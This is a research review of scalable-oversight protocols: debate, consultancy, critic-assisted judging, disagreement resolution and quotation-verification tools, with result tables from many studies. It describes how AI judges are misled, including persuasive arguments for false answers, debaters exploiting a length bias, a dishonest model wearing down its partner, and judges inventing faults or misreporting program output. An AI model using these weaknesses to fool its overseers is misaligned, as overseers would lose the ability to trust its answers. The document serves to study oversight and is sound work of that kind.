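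The proposer's program had to build a tree of n points whose subtree sizes added up to s. It rejected a request as impossible only if s was smaller than n or above the maximum. However, the lowest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other point hangs directly from the root, because the root's subtree then has size n and the other n − 1 subtrees have size 1. Without a critic, the judge checked the sample inputs and one trivial case and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the missing lower bound, the judge worked out the bound itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest possible sum for three points is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should have refused the request, and the judge rejected the program.

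In another case, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, approved a faulty program with 99% confidence despite a correct objection from the critic. The program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic named that input, although it misreported the program's output. The judge wrote a table claiming that the program handled 0 as a special case, which it did not.

To measure how common each behaviour was, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of transcripts using a questionnaire. A judge counted as checking if it did work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input or deriving the puzzle's rule. The table shows how often judges did this when their verdict was correct.

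| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing checked less once a critic was present. The drop for gpt-oss-20B is far larger than the sampling error of roughly 10 to 13 points on each rate. But a single model did the reviewing, and no person checked its ratings. The rates also cover only correct verdicts, so they do not measure how often the successful judges accepted a critic's mistake without checking it.

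Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the scores cannot show whether checking matters separately from the critic's advantage. Testing that would require pairing a good critic with a judge that does not check. The evidence that checking matters therefore comes mainly from the transcripts.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares judges that write a critique before their verdict with judges that give the verdict first, and uses both to train other models. The trained models were generally better when the judge gave its verdict first, particularly when the judge was less capable. One explanation the paper suggests is that an inaccurate critique biases a weak judge's verdict. These judges wrote their own critiques, so the evidence about independent critics is indirect, but a weak judge could be just as susceptible to someone else's critique.

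### Replacing the judge instead

Elasky and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that measure the gain from a protocol and the gain from a stronger judge on the same questions. They kept every solution and speech from the programming debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B, but replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with Qwen3.5-122B. They tried two prompts with each judge. The original prompt included instructions to trace an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, reject a program only on the basis of a concrete failing input, and lean towards approval when in doubt. The simpler prompt omitted them.

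| What the judge read | 35B, original prompt | 35B, simpler prompt | 122B, original prompt | 122B, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Solution and critique | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| Debate's lead over consultancy | 0.140 | 0.073 | 0.033 | 0.019 |

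The last lead, 0.019, could be due to chance. Debate scores stay close to 0.84 in all four columns, while consultancy scores rise with the larger judge. The larger judge therefore does without the critic what the smaller one needed the critic to do, and the two improvements are substitutes. This holds on every scale, because the smaller judge scored lower than the larger one without the critic and about the same with it.

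The interaction is −10.7 points with the original prompt and −5.4 with the simpler one. If we treat the gains as independent, the approximate 95% intervals are −15 to −6 and −9 to −2, so neither interaction is likely to be due to chance.

When the 35B judge sees only the solution and uses the original prompt, adding a critique gains 18.5 points, moving to the 122B judge gains 14.0, and doing both gains 18.6. With the simpler prompt, the critique gains 10.1 points, the larger judge 4.2, and the two together 10.0. In this experiment, the critic improved the verdicts more than the stronger judge did, and using the stronger judge as well as the critic made almost no further difference.

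The critic's own score of 0.86 probably explains why the debate scores do not change. A judge that gets most of its information from a critic will rarely do much better than the critic, so scoring above 0.85 would probably require a better critic rather than a better judge.

The 122B judge is the same model as the debaters, which limits what the swap can show about scalable oversight. That model scored 0.86 as a critic and 0.80 as a judge of the same solutions, so part of the critic's advantage came from its role rather than its size. In the tree example, the critic traced five test inputs before it took a position.

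The result also comes from a single pairing. The researchers tried a similar swap for the weaker Qwen pairing but did not report the scores because the replacement judge often got stuck repeating itself.

### How much the prompt mattered

Rewriting the prompt raised the 35B judge's consultancy score by 8.2 points, not far below the 11.3 points consultancy gained from the larger judge. Almost half of debate's original 14-point lead therefore came from instructions that lowered the judge's score when it had no critic.

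The original instructions seem to have encouraged the judge to invent faults. In one full debate, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for a supposed error in how it handled the start of a list, although the line above ruled that error out.

A simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in all four arrangements, partly because this judge more often returned verdicts in a form the researchers' software could not read. Debate had no significant lead over consultancy for this judge under either prompt.

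### Limits of the experiment

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues offer the critic's advantage only as an explanation of their own results. They advise testing the critic and the judge on a small set of questions with known answers before running debates. Each judge came from the same company as its debaters, and usually from the same model family. Related models may overlook the same mistakes, so a critic from another company might help more, though its arguments might also persuade the judge less.

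Critics wrongly rejected correct solutions in 0.8 to 1.7% of the puzzle debates and 3.0 to 10.7% of the programming debates. When tracing one program, a critic skipped a line that updates a counter, concluded that the output was wrong, and repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out. A judge can easily test a false puzzle rule against the examples, but may find a false trace convincing if it cannot run the program.

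The answer key can be wrong too, as it sometimes was in the researchers' earlier work on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks. Judges there appeared to approve 90% of wrong programs after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. When the team later reviewed all 1,140 tasks, it found problems with the instructions or tests in 646, and some of debate's apparent failures turned out to be correct verdicts. For example, one task asked for the dates from 1 to 10 January, including both ends, but its test accepted only nine dates. The judge approved the debaters' programs, which correctly returned ten, and was scored as wrong.

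Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on the judges' verdicts. From their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues concluded that models trained with debate will exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

### Critiques of summaries and code before 2025

Giving a judge a written critique is an older idea than these debates. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to point out flaws in summaries of stories and articles. People listed all the flaws they could find, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws in about the same time.

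Some flaws in that list could have been false ones that people accepted because the model suggested them. The researchers therefore asked writers to produce misleading summaries and record the flaw they planted in each. People working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for people given critiques. The writers judged about the same share of the reported flaws to be valid, 73% without critiques and 71% with them.

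Finding more flaws does not always lead to better verdicts. Before settling on the flaw-finding task, Saunders and colleagues had asked people to choose the better of two answers, counting the consensus of five unaided people as correct. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly, but the improvement from the model's critiques could have been due to chance.

They also simulated a simple debate in which an answer passes unless someone produces a valid critique of it. The researchers had a model score how valid the best available critique was, and used that score to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. This method never worked as well as having a model score the summary directly. They suspected that the scoring model favoured petty objections over serious ones. This result came from models much weaker than those of 2026.

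They also found no clear sign that, as models grew, their ability to state a flaw was catching up with their ability to tell that an answer was flawed. A critic that only says "disagree" can convey some of what it knows but can't state, but the judge has to take it on trust because there is no argument to check.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied critiques of computer code rather than summaries. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then rated critiques of the programs using the inserted bugs as a reference. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, on these ratings. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on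 a review.

The researchers estimated that matching CriticGPT's bug detection by making the model larger would take about 30 times as much computing power in pretraining. This rough extrapolation suggests that training a critic for its task can replace a large increase in model size. The comparison is between critics, so it does not show what a stronger judge would gain.

McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique in hand, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check, second reviewers without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6% of similar "flawless" answers. The difference overstates how much critiques improve reviewers' judgement, because the critic had also picked out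 the suspicious answers.

CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it found about as many real bugs as the model alone but reported fewer invented ones, because they often deleted its comments. They checked the critic's claims before accepting them, and Elasky and colleagues later found that this checking was missing in their two weakest pairings.

### Weaker critics and critiques of critiques

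A weaker model's critiques can help a stronger model improve its answers. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) tested this on two years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The weaker model solved 40% in one attempt and the stronger one 71.7%. With the weaker model's critiques, the stronger one reached 75%, or two more problems out of 60. In a related test with 16 attempts per problem, the stronger model did slightly worse with the worst of the available critiques than with none. These experiments measured the accuracy of answers rather than judges' verdicts, but they show that whether a critique helps depends on its quality.

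If a critique is too hard to judge, another model could critique it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that each further level is easier to judge than the last, and reports experiments with people and with models that support this. The method works only if the dispute gets narrower at each level. In the gpt-oss example, the critic had already narrowed the dispute to a single input, and the judge still didn't check it.

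### Dividing the judgement into parts

A critique directs the judge's attention to one part of the answer. Developers can also divide the evaluation into smaller questions that the judge answers before the final one. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), this helps only if each smaller question is easier to judge correctly than the whole. In research, some of these questions may still be hard enough that experts disagree, such as how much weight a particular experiment deserves.

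*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tests splitting the judge's task into two steps on factual claims with mixed evidence. Judges may answer that the evidence conflicts, but they often pick a side anyway. In the two-step version, the judge first lists the evidence for and against the claim, then reads the list before giving a verdict. This corrected 24 of 44, 20 of 45, 30 of 72 and 14 of 32 such errors for the four judges tested, or roughly half at best. For the strongest judge, most of the apparent improvement came from answering "conflicting" more often overall, even when the evidence pointed one way. Having the relevant evidence in view was not enough, as with the judge that ignored a correct counterexample.

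Accuracy also depends on how researchers use the partial judgements. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a small study with one judge model, dividing the evaluation helped when the researchers used the parts to sort the answers into groups, but not when they added the parts into a single score. The same judge's scores lowered accuracy by 10 points relative to a majority vote under one rule and raised it by 6.7 points under another. The better rule, which used neither a stronger judge nor a critic, let the judge overturn the majority only when it had specific evidence. The judge did so in 8 of 30 cases and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

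Research is harder to check than a program with hidden tests. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, a research note from November, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found little or no benefit from debate over a lone judge for checking research.

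## Cooperative protocols and weak judges

In proposer-critic debate, the critic may agree with the proposer's solution, but the proposer defends the same solution throughout. Other protocols let the models change their answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents one of these, called disagreement resolution. The idea comes from human mediation, in which a mediator helps two parties settle a dispute themselves instead of ruling on it.

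### How two models settle a disagreement

1. Two models answer the same multiple-choice question independently and give their reasoning in four or five steps.
2. If the answers differ, each model reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict, and says who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
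4. The models repeat the second and third steps until they agree, for at most five turns.
5. The judge reads the final answers and reasoning and gives a verdict. It may reject an answer on which the models agree.

One question asks for the intermediate result in a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, based on 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7. Each model adopted the other's answer in the first turn, and both switched back in the second. In the third, GPT-4o changed to 3/7 again and Claude kept that answer, noting that GPT-4o's original calculation used only three of the numbers. The judge accepted 3/7.

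Claude abandoned a correct solution in the first turn. If GPT-4o had kept its own answer in that turn, the two models would have agreed on 6, which was wrong, and stopped.

### Results with weak judges

Jiang and colleagues used 620 questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level subjects) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). On each question, two models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives average accuracy for each pair of stronger models.

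| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better model of the pair, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The unaided judge chose from all the options, while judges in the other arrangements chose between two. Average accuracy with debate was no better than guessing between those two, so debate helped these judges, on average, only by narrowing the options.

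Judges did 7.8 points better with two independent consultants (double consultancy) than with debate, so letting the models reply to each other seems to have made the verdicts worse.

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, questions and judge, eight of them by a statistically significant margin. Its results against two independent consultants were less consistent. It was 13 points ahead with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, but almost 3 points behind with GPT-4o and Claude.

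That deficit came mostly from Humanity's Last Exam, where judges were about 38% accurate when GPT-4o and Claude used disagreement resolution and 57% accurate when the two models acted as independent consultants. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a long exchange may be too hard to follow on such complex questions. A simpler explanation is that the two models usually agreed on a wrong answer. They almost always reached agreement and the judge almost always accepted it, so 38% accuracy means that about six in ten exchanges ended this way.

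### How little the judge's ability matters

The paper's accuracy formula shows why the choice of judge makes so little difference. In words, it is

Accuracy ≈ (chance that the models agree on the right answer × chance that the judge accepts it) + (chance that they still disagree × chance that the judge then picks the right answer)

The judge's ability affects accuracy only through the second term, which was tiny. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the models still disagreed at the end of only 12 of 619 completed exchanges. Judging those 12 perfectly instead of by coin toss would have raised overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

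Averaging the published results by judge shows the same thing.

| | Gemma-3-4B as judge | GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| Two independent consultants | 54.6% | 59.4% |
| Disagreement resolution | 61.9% | 62.2% |

GPT-4o mini was about five points more accurate than Gemma-3-4B when choosing between two arguments, but the two judges did equally well with disagreement resolution.

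Jiang and colleagues also added GPT-4 as a judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair and ranked the three judges on each dataset by their unaided accuracy. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones. Cooperation and a stronger judge therefore look like substitutes. But the ranking is fragile. On GPQA, the order of the two small judges depended on two questions, since they answered 31 and 33 of 126 correctly.

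The paper proves three theorems about this setting.

- Outside advice is guaranteed to help a judge only if at least one adviser is more capable than the judge. Otherwise, two weak advisers could agree on a wrong answer and mislead a judge who would have done better alone.
- When the models nearly always agree, accuracy depends mainly on the models and very little on the judge.
- If the judge is weak enough and both models are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right, disagreement resolution is at least as accurate as debate.

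The second theorem assumes that the judge almost always accepts an agreed answer. A judge that could spot and overrule a false agreement would matter a great deal, but the formula leaves out that possibility.

In the third theorem, a judge who can only guess between two debaters is right half the time, while well-calibrated models agree on the truth at least 1 − 8β of the time. Here β is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome. This lower limit exceeds one half only if β is below 0.0625. The lowest value in the experiment was 0.068, and only for turns in which a model corrected its own mistake. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect an advantage over debate, but does not guarantee one for these models.

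### Helping the judge or bypassing it

GPT-4o mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which the models agreed, although its instructions allowed it to reject them. More than 200 of the accepted answers were wrong. A rule that accepted every agreed answer would have done just as well, so the protocol resembles OpenTrust, a hypothetical protocol in which the judge always accepts the AI system's answer.

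A laboratory that ignored the exchange and followed the better model would have been right 64.6% of the time, compared with 62.1% for disagreement resolution. The better model was Claude or Kimi K2 on all three datasets, so a short test on questions with known answers would probably have identified it. GPT-4o, the weaker partner, changed its answer in 86% of its turns and Claude in 46%, which tends to move the pair towards Claude's answer.

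But the exchange did more than pick out the better model. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller sample in which each model was initially right about half the time, so following either one would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged 58.8% and debate 42.4%. The gain depended on question difficulty. Disagreement resolution scored about 71% on GPQA and 62% on SuperGPQA, but only 43% on Humanity's Last Exam, where discussion led the models to the wrong answer more often than the right one.

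The models could thus correct each other on questions they were capable of answering, and the judge contributed almost nothing. This can help get more correct answers from models that are trying to give them, but it is weak evidence that a less capable judge can supervise such models.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow their instructions and reason reliably. They say that a dishonest model would be about equally dangerous in debate and in disagreement resolution. This seems too generous to disagreement resolution, their own protocol. Debate gives the other model a reason to keep exposing a lie, but in disagreement resolution a liar could hold on to a wrong answer until its partner gave way. The partner would offer little resistance if it changed its answer as readily as GPT-4o.

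Honest models can also agree on a mistake, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap and attribute to poor calibration. Models that moved to a wrong answer, or stayed with one, were often as confident as models that had found the right one, so their confidence did little to help their partner or the judge spot the mistake. When the researchers told one model to be more or less agreeable, accuracy on GPQA stayed between 66.7% and 68.3%.

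The same problem appears in other experiments without a separate judge. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had three models from different companies discuss questions from MMLU-Pro. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and they ended up unanimously choosing a wrong answer on 23.9% of these. The rate was 12.1% in mathematics and 34.8% in law. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of models usually settled on the answer that already had majority support, which was also the most common way they reached a wrong unanimous answer. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found that further discussion rarely resolved initial disagreements correctly.

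Some of these agreements may be superficial. *Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) examined the internal activity of models that gave in to a unanimous majority. The models still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer while stating the majority's answer. A judge who sees only the final position would miss this.

Wang and colleagues try to catch cases where the models agree on a wrong answer before anyone acts on it. Each model assigns a probability to every option, and the system averages them. It then uses questions with known answers to set a cutoff that should keep the correct option about 95% of the time. If more than one option passes the cutoff, a person decides. This would have sent 81.9% of the wrong agreements to a person, along with 31.9% of the right ones. On law questions, it hardly distinguished wrong agreements from right ones, flagging 97.5% and 95.9% of them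 respectively. A simpler rule, which flagged any answer with an average probability below 95%, did about as well overall.

Disagreement resolution also begins only when the two models disagree, so it never examines a mistake that both make from the start. The 620 test questions excluded such cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their mistakes when they are more accurate or come from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as capability rises. If this continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may never be discussed.

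### Cooperation without having to agree

Models can cooperate and still leave the judge to settle their disagreement. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared a protocol of this kind with competitive debate and with discussion that aims for consensus. The task was to find mistakes in GPT-4's responses. In the cooperative protocol, each debater defends an answer but must also supply missing evidence, accept the other's valid points, and name a possible flaw in its own argument.

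The table gives F2 scores averaged over ten runs. F2 is a variant of F1 that penalises a missed mistake more than a false alarm. The first model in each pair also served as the judge in the competitive and collaborative formats.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
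| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

These scores flatter any protocol that makes the judge readier to report a mistake. If precision is the share of flagged responses that really contain a mistake, and recall is the share of mistakes flagged, then

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

About 62% of the responses contained a mistake. A judge that flagged every response would have 100% recall and 62% precision, for an F2 of about 89, higher than any score in the table. The large lead over competitive debate may therefore come as much from flagging more responses as from better judgement.

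Chen and colleagues report that changing the judge moved the collaborative score by 0.03 points and the competitive score by 22.88. Over the ten runs, swapping the roles of GPT-4o mini and Llama changed the scores by about half a point and nine points respectively. Both models are capable judges, but another test used a much weaker one. Two copies of GPT-4o mini debated, and Mistral 7B replaced GPT-4o mini as judge. The collaborative score fell from 80.9 to 74.4 and the competitive score from 61.2 to 53.2, so the judge's ability still mattered under cooperation when the judge had a real disagreement to settle. Neither format helped with either judge, since GPT-4o mini scored 82.2 working alone.

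The paper also argues mathematically that collaboration should do at least as well as consensus-seeking, which should do at least as well as competition. Part of this ordering comes from the definitions, which assume the worst possible outcome when debaters compete and the best when they cooperate. The argument against seeking consensus is sounder. A judge who sees only what the models agree on can't know more than one who also sees where they differ, and the omitted disagreement might have changed the verdict.

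## Verified quotations and the format of arguments

A judge who hears both sides of a disagreement still has to decide which statements to believe. When the judge cannot see the source text, a quotation tool helps by marking which quotes appear in it.

### How the tool works

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the debater had to put tags around every quotation from a story. Khan and colleagues used a similar method in 2024.

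1. The debater writes an argument and marks each quotation with tags.
2. The software strips the punctuation from the quotation and the story, converts both to lower case, and looks for the quotation in the story as one unbroken string.
3. If it finds a match, it labels the quotation as verified. If not, it labels it as unverified. It ignores quotations without tags.
4. The judge reads the labelled argument, with instructions to trust only verified quotations. The debaters see the labels in later rounds.

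Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. The researchers warned debaters that unverified quotations would count against them, and encouraged them to point out when an opponent had quoted nothing.

### Genuine words, misleading selection

The tool checks only the wording of a quotation, not its meaning. If a character in a story says, "I never believed he was a spy," a debater could quote "he was a spy" and the tool would verify it. The tool also ignores punctuation, so it would verify a question quoted as a statement.

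The tool also cannot show what a debater has left out. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong verdicts that human judges gave in their main experiment. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. These cases made up about 16% of all consultancies, 22% of which ended in a wrong verdict.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. Genuine quotations in that answer therefore offer limited protection.

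In a debate, the opponent can quote a passage that the other debater left out, but has to find it first. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer chose quotations poorly. Some of these debaters repeated a quotation when the story contained a decisive one they hadn't used. In 26% of the wrong verdicts, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. These categories overlap because a verdict could have several causes.

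### Quotations with and without arguments

Khan and colleagues compared three formats, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role, and found that judges did better with quotations alone. The formats ranked in the same order in debate and consultancy.

| What the debater or consultant could write | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Quotations only | Highest |
| Quotations and arguments | In between |
| Arguments only | Lowest |

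Without quotations, a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Adding arguments to the quotations also helped the wrong side, presumably because the model could explain away awkward passages or make irrelevant ones seem important. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find transcripts with arguments more natural to read and real systems give explanations.

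The comparison does not isolate the value of verification, because the arguments-only format removed the quotations along with the labels. Debaters in the quotations-only format may also have used the free space for extra passages from the story. If so, part of the improvement came from additional information rather than the absence of persuasion.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), an earlier experiment with human judges, also found no benefit from arguments. Judges saw extracts from a passage, with or without arguments about them. Arguments slightly lowered accuracy when judges had little incentive to abstain if unsure, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the incentive was stronger.

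*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) shows that persuasive text can mislead a weak judge. One model gave the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question, another argued for a false one, and a model of the same type judged between them. The five models tested had only 3 to 14 billion parameters, but even the smaller ones could write arguments that led the judge to reject the correct answer, often with high confidence.

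The format of an argument can also tie quotations more closely to individual claims. In an experiment by the research organisation Ought (2020), participants saw a single subclaim of a longer argument, with its supporting quotations and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Judges in this format do not have to weigh the whole argument at once, and they should notice an irrelevant quotation more easily when it appears beside the one claim it has to support. Omissions can still mislead a judge who sees only the selected quotations.

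### Judges who ignored the labels

A quotation tool helps only if the judge takes notice of it. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by altering the labels in finished debates. They either removed one debater's quotation tags or relabeled that debater's verified quotations as unverified, without changing the wording.

With the researchers' original judge prompt, these changes made almost no difference to accuracy. The judge accepted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. The researchers then explained the tool more explicitly and added advice about quotations to the judge's reasoning steps. With the new prompt, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were labelled unverified and low when the right side's were.

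The labels and the judge's instructions therefore complement each other, because the labels had little value until the judge used them. The instructions improved the judge without requiring a larger model, but Khan and colleagues reported that model judges still sometimes believed quotations they had been told to distrust.

A strict judge can make the opposite mistake and dismiss good evidence, because the tool labels a quotation as unverified if an honest debater gets even one word wrong. This seems to have been rare among the human verdicts. Unverified quotations from the honest side contributed to 3% of the wrong consultancy verdicts and none of the wrong debate verdicts. However, GPT-4-Turbo quoted mostly word for word, and weaker debaters invented more passages.

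### Quotations compared with a stronger judge

In consultancy, the quotation tool raised accuracy, while replacing the judge with a stronger model barely did.

In debate, both quotations and stronger judges raised accuracy. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and GPT-4-Turbo in 76%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The honest side's poor choice of evidence contributed to about two thirds of the human judges' errors, so perfect quotation choices could have raised their accuracy by at most about 8 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 8 points apply only to the stronger judges and to using quotations better rather than introducing them.

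Khan and colleagues used only one judge model when they compared quotations with arguments, so their test cannot show whether a weaker judge would gain more from quotations alone. It might, if persuasive arguments mislead weak judges most.

### Longer arguments and limits on length

Model judges also tended to favour longer arguments, even poor ones. When Khan and colleagues had debaters revise their arguments after a critique, the revised arguments won more often but were also much longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the debaters had improved.

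To test the effect of argument length, Khan and colleagues instructed Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, then entered the six debaters in a tournament on 291 questions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, longer arguments earned notably higher ratings. Some of this advantage may have been deserved, because a longer argument has room for more evidence. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that a bias toward length is difficult to separate from the quality of the arguments.

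The researchers responded by enforcing the word limits strictly. They asked debaters for 100 words, with a minimum of 70, and consultants for 200, with a minimum of 140. They generated three candidates for every draft they needed and truncated overlong ones if too few met the limits. These limits give debaters less opportunity to exploit the judge's bias, though they don't remove it.

Length seems to matter less to human judges. In one trial, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words, using 32 questions and 578 verdicts. Across all their trials, human judges' accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92%, so any effect of length was probably small. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge and 38% saw no difference.

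Another trial tested whether debate had beaten consultancy only because debates contained more text. With transcripts of equal length, debate still produced more accurate verdicts, although this trial used just 16 questions.

Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words for a different reason: to hold human readers' attention. They also required debaters to keep to one consistent position. Without that rule, models trained to be truthful might have ended up giving the same answer in different words, leaving the judge with no real choice.

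### Evidence when there is no source text

Mathematics and programming have no story to quote from, but other tools can confirm part of an argument.

| Check | What it confirms | What the judge still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation tool | The words appear in the source text | Whether they support the answer in context |
| Retrieved document | The document contains the cited evidence | Whether the document is reliable and representative |
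| Running a program | The program gives a certain output for a certain input | Whether that output is correct |
| Proof checker | Each step follows from the rules and earlier steps | Whether the formal statement matches the original question |

A failed program run can be stronger evidence than a quotation. If a program gives a wrong output for one permitted input, the program is faulty, no matter who chose the input or why. Successful runs are easier to misuse, because a proposer can select inputs that happen to work.

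Experiments on tasks where the judge can see the whole problem suggest that an argument is most useful when it points to something the judge can check. In early trials by Elasky and Nakasako, judges of ARC-AGI puzzles did as well with only the stronger models' answers as with the best debate or consultancy format. In later experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the gains came where judges checked the critic's objections.

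Elasky and colleagues report that the judges in the unsuccessful pairings made elementary arithmetic mistakes even when they did check an argument. Running the program would have done some of the checking for them. When gpt-oss-20B approved a program that printed 4 for an input of 0, running it would have shown that the critic had misreported the output and that the judge was wrong to say the program treated 0 as a special case.

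This suggests that program runs would help weak judges more than strong ones, which can trace a program themselves. If so, running the code would partly substitute for a stronger judge. But the judge would still need to know the correct output and act on the result. A model may ignore a reliable label it is shown, as happened with Khan and colleagues' first judge prompt. The cleanest test would give weak and strong judges the same debates with and without the results of program runs.

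Retrieved documents are closer to the original quotation tool. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* told debaters using reference sources to put evidence in tags and include each source's web address. A judge can open these sources, unlike a hidden story. However, both sides of a factual controversy can find real documents to cite, so the judge has to assess the sources as well as the passages.

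The amount of possible evidence is another difficulty. A debater can search all of a 7,000-token story for the decisive line, but Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work as well on scientific questions, where the relevant evidence might be spread across the published literature. They also note that stronger models may know things from training that they cannot easily cite, and no quotation tool can verify that knowledge.

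## Rounds, speaking order and cross-examination

A decisive passage helps only if someone has a chance to use it. Further rounds allow rebuttals. In the debate about Teena, debater A could expose a misleading quotation because there was a second round. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, two agents take turns making short statements before a human judge, so one of them always has the last word. Most later experiments had both debaters write at the same time, which removes the advantage of speaking last. Questions push a debater to commit to a position instead of adjusting it later.

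### How many rounds a judge needs

Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six on 400 questions about stories. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. With more rounds, GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. Longer debates therefore widened the gap between the weak judge and the strong one.

Khan and colleagues used three rounds in their other experiments anyway, because three was the fewest that let a debater open, attack and then defend. Three rounds also gave human judges two chances to ask questions. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. But the researchers compared different numbers of rounds only with model judges, so they could not check whether people would have judged longer debates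 better.

It is unclear why extra rounds failed to help. Khan and colleagues suggest that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive to model judges as the debate goes on, partly because the other debater chooses quotations badly. But in their data on draft selection, the copy of GPT-4-Turbo that picked the most persuasive drafts rated the wrong side's drafts lower in later rounds and the right side's higher. It compared each draft with a stock reply, so its ratings may not match the verdict of a judge reading a whole debate. Length may also be a cause, since more rounds usually mean more text and a weak judge can lose track of it. Comparing three short rounds with one long one would separate the effects of rebuttal and length.

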